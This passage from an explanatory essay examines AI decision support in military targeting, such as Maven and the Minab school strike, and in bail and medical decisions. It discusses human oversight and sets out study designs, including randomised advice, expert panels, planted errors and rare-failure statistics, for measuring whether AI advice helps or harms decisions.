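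Palantir has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Centcom also tightened its targeting procedures. A Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting, 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, describes dozens of adjustments to Maven and new public data on where civilians are. It also says that some defence officials and experts privately think the risk of another such strike is still high.

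These checks could have caught the mistake at Minab, because public maps or the school's website would have contradicted the military's record. They would be less useful for a school with no website in a poorly mapped area. They also give staff more reason to expect the machine to catch mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are wrong and staff working by hand find 12, leaving eight. If an AI check finds 15 and staff, working at the same rate as before, find three of the other five, two errors remain. If staff stop checking, five remain, which is still fewer than eight. But if the AI finds only ten in a country with poor public data, and staff have stopped checking, ten errors remain, more than when staff worked by hand.

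### Human approval and human control

US policy requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In September 2026, witnesses before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, questioned whether a person's formal approval meets that aim when AI has shaped everything the person sees. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She argued that the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes.

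The commission opened with a case that did not involve AI. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, the squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The officials who approved the Minab strike were working from a database entry, so requiring a human to decide would not have given them the face-to-face view that Ellison had.

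In 2024, the US and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls the agreement encouraging but argues that AI elsewhere in nuclear command and control could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists shorter decision times and human trust in AI among the dangers. It also finds that AI could reduce nuclear risk, for example by making nuclear forces more likely to survive an attack, which would give leaders less reason to act on the first warning.

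The Pentagon argues that AI will help it win wars by speeding up decisions. In its 2023 AI strategy, it called for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). In its 2026 strategy, it calls for an "AI-first" force, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has promised to remove bureaucratic barriers so that about three million personnel can use the technology. Officials worry that the US will otherwise fall behind China. Cooper says that AI helps staff process vast amounts of information quickly, and that humans still decide what to attack and when.

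Speed can also protect people. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the commission that AI can help verify intelligence, detect changes in imagery and set priorities when drones or missiles are approaching. An AI that had noticed the new walls in Minab could have prevented the strike. Speed is easiest to justify when an enemy sets the deadline, as the crew in Kuwait believed when they fired on the Tornado. At Minab, the planners set the deadline themselves and could have moved doubtful targets to the second day. Delay might have given the enemy time to move weapons or strike back, which is a reason to hurry strikes on missile launchers but doesn't justify rushing every building on a list of 1,000.

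The witnesses proposed ways to make approval more meaningful. Mysyshyn wanted tests of whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for specialised training and for attention to whether anyone can reconstruct a recommendation afterwards. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. Better reporting could show which safeguards fail, although it would not stop a strike.

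### Decisions that nobody investigates

These cases became public because an ally died, a school was destroyed or somebody talked to a journalist. If an AI system had identified another building on the same list as a clinic, and staff had removed it, there would have been no victims and probably no inquiry. Nobody outside the military can tell whether the anomalies that Palantir's new checks have caught include errors of this kind or only harmless discrepancies.

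According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The school strike was one of these thousands of strikes, but the error rate is unknown because investigators have not examined every strike. There were also few strikes without Maven to compare with the rest. Feldstein asked the commission how far the Pentagon was collecting data and verifying its accuracy across the strikes.

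*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after the US military began early experiments with AI there. Harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This does not show that AI caused the increase, because a military may change its targets, rules and number of strikes at the same time as its software.

It is also uncertain what would have happened in the individual cases without the software. The analyst might have read the ship's manifest correctly without the chatbot, made the same mistake or never had time to look at it. If Patriot had not classified targets automatically, the Tornado's crew might have lived, but Patriot crews would have had less chance of stopping the ballistic missiles that Iraq fired.

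## Measuring loss when the right answer is not known

For many urgent decisions, nobody has a correct answer to score against. A government that bombs a camp to stop a suspected attack never learns whether the attack would have happened. A legislature that passes an emergency bill may wait years to see how ministers use the powers, and by then other events will have affected the result. Disasters are also rare, so most reckless decisions turn out fine. Anyone judging by results would usually praise officials who ignored a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster.

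Researchers can still test whether advice helps, but each method relies on assumptions that stand in for the missing answer.

### Randomised advice when only some outcomes are visible

When the police arrest someone in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. If the judge accepts a signature bond, the court later learns whether the person was arrested again, but if the judge requires cash bail, nobody can know what the person would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

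In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) use a randomised trial to get around part of this problem. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment used age and criminal history to score each person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation for bail or a bond. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases.

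A bond is a mistake if the person commits a new crime, and bail is a mistake if the person would have committed none on a bond. Nobody can observe unnecessary bail directly, but researchers can use the framework to calculate how much advice increases or reduces it. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the recommendation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Bond, then a new arrest | 200 | 180 |
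| Bond, no new arrest | 600 | 580 |
| Cash bail | 200 | 240 |

Because the researchers assigned the recommendations at random, about the same number of people in each column would have stayed out of trouble on a bond. With the recommendation, the judge gave bonds to 20 fewer of these people, so 20 more must have received unnecessary bail. The total number who received unnecessary bail is still unknown, and could be anywhere from 0 to 200 without the recommendation.

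In general:

change in loss = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) − ℓ × (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

*R* is the share of all cases that end in a bond and a new arrest, and *S* is the share that end in a bond and no new arrest. The subscript is 1 with advice and 0 without it. A bond followed by a new arrest counts as a loss of 1, and unnecessary bail counts as a loss of ℓ. In the example, advice changes the loss by −0.02 + 0.02ℓ, so it reduces the loss if unnecessary bail is less serious than a new arrest.

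The calculation also assumes that advice affects what people do only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if the judge told someone their risk score and this changed their behaviour. The calculation further assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. To make this more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests in their data.

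Across 1,891 cases, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 69.9 per cent of the time when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5 per cent when the judge had. But the judge required bail about as often either way (25.2 and 25.6 per cent), and seeing the recommendation did not measurably change the rate of mistakes.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only the range in which its performance must lie. The algorithm would have required bail in about 36 per cent of cases and imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. When the outcome measured was new crime, they concluded that the judge was better than the algorithm if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken bond. Below that ratio, they could not determine which was better. Llama 3, a language model, would also have imposed more unnecessary bail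 than the judge.

These interim results cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. Harvard's news article about the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), describes them as one judge's track record. Other judges may have more to gain from advice. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reports.

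The framework also counts bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a bond, even if they would also commit it after bail. Applied to emergency powers, it would count restrictions as correct whenever a crisis would have been severe without them, even if the restrictions did nothing to reduce it.

This method could work for a security team that decides hundreds of times a year whether to disconnect a computer after a warning. When the team leaves a computer connected, it will see whether an attack follows. A legislature casts too few emergency votes for such a trial, so researchers have to simulate the votes.

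### Panels with and without an adviser

Researchers can give the same simulated emergency to many panels and randomly assign an AI adviser to half of them. Any difference between the two groups' decisions beyond chance is then due to the adviser. This comparison shows only whether advice changes decisions, so someone still has to judge whether the change is an improvement.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used this design for a charitable donation, which has no right answer. Participants discussed their choice with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. So asking panels whether an adviser was useful is a poor way to find out whether it influenced them. The average donation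 can also stay the same when advice influences people, if it makes some give more and others give less.

Keeping each panel in one group is safer, because using an adviser can change how people later decide without it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with the effects of repeated use. They separate the effect of first using an adviser from the effect of becoming used to it. Suppose an adviser at first prevents 10 mistakes per 100 decisions, but after a month its users check less and make 12 more. The overall effect is then 2 extra mistakes per 100 decisions, which a one-day experiment would miss.

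Wang and Baiocchi propose a study in which some people always have the adviser, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. The people who stop show whether their own skills have improved or declined. The bail trial instead switched the advice on and off from case to case. An earlier analysis of that trial found no sign that advice in one case affected the next, but the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

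Panels without an adviser must also avoid using their own chatbots. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) excluded 17 of 900 people from an online test for using outside AI.

### Comparison with an expert panel

Experts with more time can rate the options in advance, and researchers can then score hurried decisions against those ratings. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, did this with 228 US critical-care physicians. The physicians chose treatments for complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and took a median of 106 seconds per case. A panel of five specialists had already scored every possible treatment.

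| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice was clearly better than none, but a single recommendation was clearly better than a list of options to avoid. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often did well by choosing a slightly different treatment. An experiment that recorded only whether physicians accepted the advice would have counted these choices as rejections, although the advice may have prompted them to reconsider the case.

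Sivaraman and colleagues also tested the AI on the records of 6,928 patients, and its recommendations looked better overall than the original clinicians' decisions. The test gave more weight to cases in which the clinician did what the AI would have recommended. It assumed that the records contained everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the patient's recovery. The AI's advantage disappeared in several groups of complex cases, so a good average result on past records is weak evidence of how well the AI would advise on the hardest decisions.

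Expert panels can also be wrong. Suppose advice raises participants' accuracy on a yes-or-no question from 70 to 80 per cent, and the panel is right 90 per cent of the time. If the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the participants' mistakes, accuracy measured against the panel's answers rises only from 66 to 74 per cent, which understates the benefit. Mistakes that the panel shares with participants are worse. If the experts rely on the same faulty AI summary, they will mark participants who believed it as right and those who noticed the fault as wrong.

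Experts should therefore work from the original documents without knowing who had an adviser. Their sessions should be short, because people evaluating AI-generated text in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gradually became more willing to accept speculative content as "good enough". Researchers can test the panel by mixing in questions with known answers. If the experts remain split three to two after extra time, treating the majority view as ground truth would hide real uncertainty.

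### Scoring the forecasts behind a decision

A vote may have no right answer, but it often depends on forecasts that do. Before voting, the legislator could estimate the chance that hospitals will run out of beds within two weeks of the bill passing, or that a minister will renew the powers. Researchers can score each forecast with the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. On average, people get their best score by stating the probability they believe.

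Forecasts about the rejected option can't be scored. If the bill passes, nobody learns how many beds hospitals would have needed without it. Forecasts about one emergency also tend to succeed or fail together, so 20 of them may provide little more information than one. Better forecasts don't guarantee a better vote either, since an adviser could improve the legislator's estimates without mentioning a more limited version of the bill.

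Mizrak and colleagues applied the same score to people's confidence in their own decisions. When wrong advice sounded confident, people were right 40 per cent of the time but rated their confidence at 63 out of 100. An equally overconfident official may see no need for a second opinion.

### Planted errors

Researchers can also put a known mistake into otherwise sound advice, so that they know the right answer on at least that point. For example, they can know that a summary gives the wrong expiry date without knowing how the legislator should vote.

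The method assumes that planted errors resemble the ones an AI makes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used errors that could plausibly come from misreading a task or reasoning incompletely, and avoided obvious blunders. Each planted error must also be a real and important mistake. In *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI can find flaws in research designs, human reviewers first compare the original design with the altered one and pick the sounder. They then see the flaw and judge whether it is valid, ambiguous or invalid. Lawyers could use the same procedure to check errors planted in a bill summary and remove any that are matters of interpretation.

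Researchers need to include many different errors as well as many participants. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI checked 24 medical models for planted flaws three times each and found them in 69 of 72 attempts. But the three attempts on each model always agreed, so the test contained only 24 independent results, and the true success rate could plausibly be between 80 and 99 per cent. Similarly, testing a thousand people on one flawed summary gives precise evidence about that flaw but very little about others.

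Participants may also expect a trick. Mizrak and colleagues gave 780 employees 24 workplace decisions with advice that was wrong half the time, which was good reason for suspicion. People probably check less when an adviser is nearly always right, so such a test may overstate how many errors they catch at work. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving each person several sound summaries before a single flawed one, and by asking afterwards whether they suspected a test.

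To measure false alarms, researchers also need cases in which the AI's advice is correct. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal online content, gave each of 300 AI-assisted participants such a case. Without these cases, researchers can't tell people who recognise errors from people who distrust all advice.

To measure the effect of time pressure, a study must vary it separately from the errors in the advice. In Mizrak and colleagues' test, people accepted 30.8 per cent of wrong advice under time pressure and 35.1 per cent without it. But the timed and untimed decisions were about different problems, so the difference is not evidence that time pressure made people more careful.

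### Records of what people checked

Someone may reject a wrong summary because they read the bill or because they dislike the government. Records of which pages people opened, and for how long, can help show which reason applies.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies they compared examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. They also separate trying to check from finding an error. Suppose that 100 people miss the renewal clause, 70 because they never opened the page and 30 because they opened it but misunderstood it. The first group may need more time or a prompt to look, while clearer drafting would help the second group more.

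In Liu and Sinchaisri's city-manager game, players had to enter a code within a time limit before they could see a personal AI's advice, which made one kind of effort visible. But a log of such actions can't show what a person understood. Someone may open a page without reading it, and an expert may already know what it says. Skipping a check can also be sensible, as in the earlier model of reduced checking, so these records are more useful for explaining a decision than for judging how good it was.

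### An illustrative experiment on an emergency bill

The following design combines several of these methods. It is an illustration, and all its results are invented.

Legislative staff and local councillors read a 40-page emergency bill and decide whether to approve it, reject it or propose an amendment. The bill's powers expire after 30 days, but a clause on page 31 lets a minister renew them without another vote. Researchers randomly assign participants to one of three conditions:

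- no AI adviser
- an AI summary that correctly describes the renewal clause
- the same summary with one sentence changed, so that it wrongly says the powers must end after 30 days

Half the people in each condition have 20 minutes and half have two hours, which makes six groups. After voting, everyone explains in their own words how and when the powers end. An answer that mentions renewal counts as detection. People without an adviser can find the same clause even though they have no faulty summary to correct, so researchers can compare all six groups.

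A panel that doesn't know the results estimates the harm of each possible vote in advance. Suppose for simplicity that everyone who finds the clause proposes an amendment, which has an expected harm of 10 units because it delays the response, and that everyone who misses the clause approves the bill as written, which has an expected harm of 60 units.

| Deadline | Adviser | Found the clause | Expected harm |
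|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | None | 60% | 30 |
| 20 minutes | Sound | 90% | 15 |
| 20 minutes | Flawed | 45% | 37.5 |
| 2 hours | None | 85% | 17.5 |
| 2 hours | Sound | 95% | 12.5 |
| 2 hours | Flawed | 60% | 30 |

When people have 20 minutes, a sound summary prevents 15 units of harm and a flawed one adds 7.5, so the adviser reduces harm on average if fewer than two-thirds of its summaries are flawed. When they have two hours, a sound summary prevents only 5 units and a flawed one adds 12.5, so the adviser reduces harm only if fewer than about 29 per cent are flawed. On these figures, an adviser with a flaw rate between those two limits would help people who have 20 minutes but harm those who have time to read the bill.

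Researchers need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 45 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Six groups would need 1,020 people. If panels of five vote together, each panel provides only one decision, so the total rises to 5,100.

Testing whether the deadline changes how much harm a flawed summary does requires even more people. In the table, the flawed summary reduces detection by 15 percentage points under the short deadline and 25 under the long one. Researchers would need about 670 people in each of the four groups involved to measure that ten-point difference reliably. Few parliaments could supply that many members, so researchers would have to study staff or members of the public and argue that legislators would behave similarly. They would also have to repeat the experiment with other bills and flaws.

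### Failures too rare to observe

Suppose an organisation runs 300 realistic exercises with an AI adviser and none ends in disaster. The true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, because at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent exercises (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without a failure, the upper 95 per cent limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

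A 1 per cent failure rate would mean ten wrong targets in an attack on 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 exercises without a failure, and even those would provide little evidence about emergencies unlike the exercises.

Planted errors offer a partial way around this limit, because researchers can estimate the two parts of a failure separately:

chance of failure = chance that the AI makes the error × chance that people miss it

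Researchers can test the AI on thousands of old bills without involving any decision-makers. If it makes a serious error in one in 500 summaries, and people miss 55 per cent of similar planted errors, about 1.1 in every 1,000 summaries will mislead someone. This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. The estimate will be too low if the AI makes most of its errors on confusing bills, where people are also most likely to miss them.

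### Pricing irreversible outcomes

Estimates of expected harm should also include the harm of making a choice that nobody can undo. Part of that harm is losing the chance to change course after learning more. Suppose there is an even chance that emergency powers will still be necessary after two weeks. A permanent law that nobody can repeal does 100 units of harm if they aren't necessary, so its expected harm is 50 units. A two-week law does 10 units of harm because legislators must vote again, but by then they will know whether to renew it. If an experiment recorded only "yes" votes, its results wouldn't distinguish between the two laws.

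The results of delay can also be irreversible, as when a missile is approaching, so researchers have to assign losses to them in the same way as to the results of action.

Some people may refuse to assign any finite loss to a disaster such as nuclear war. But if the loss is infinite, even a tiny difference in the chance of disaster outweighs everything else, and no experiment of realistic size could measure such a difference. Researchers can instead report ordinary harm and the estimated chance of an irreversible disaster separately. They can also report how large a loss would change their conclusion, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did for unnecessary bail. Elected officials could choose a range of acceptable values for the loss before they see the results, so that nobody can pick a value afterwards to favour or reject the adviser.
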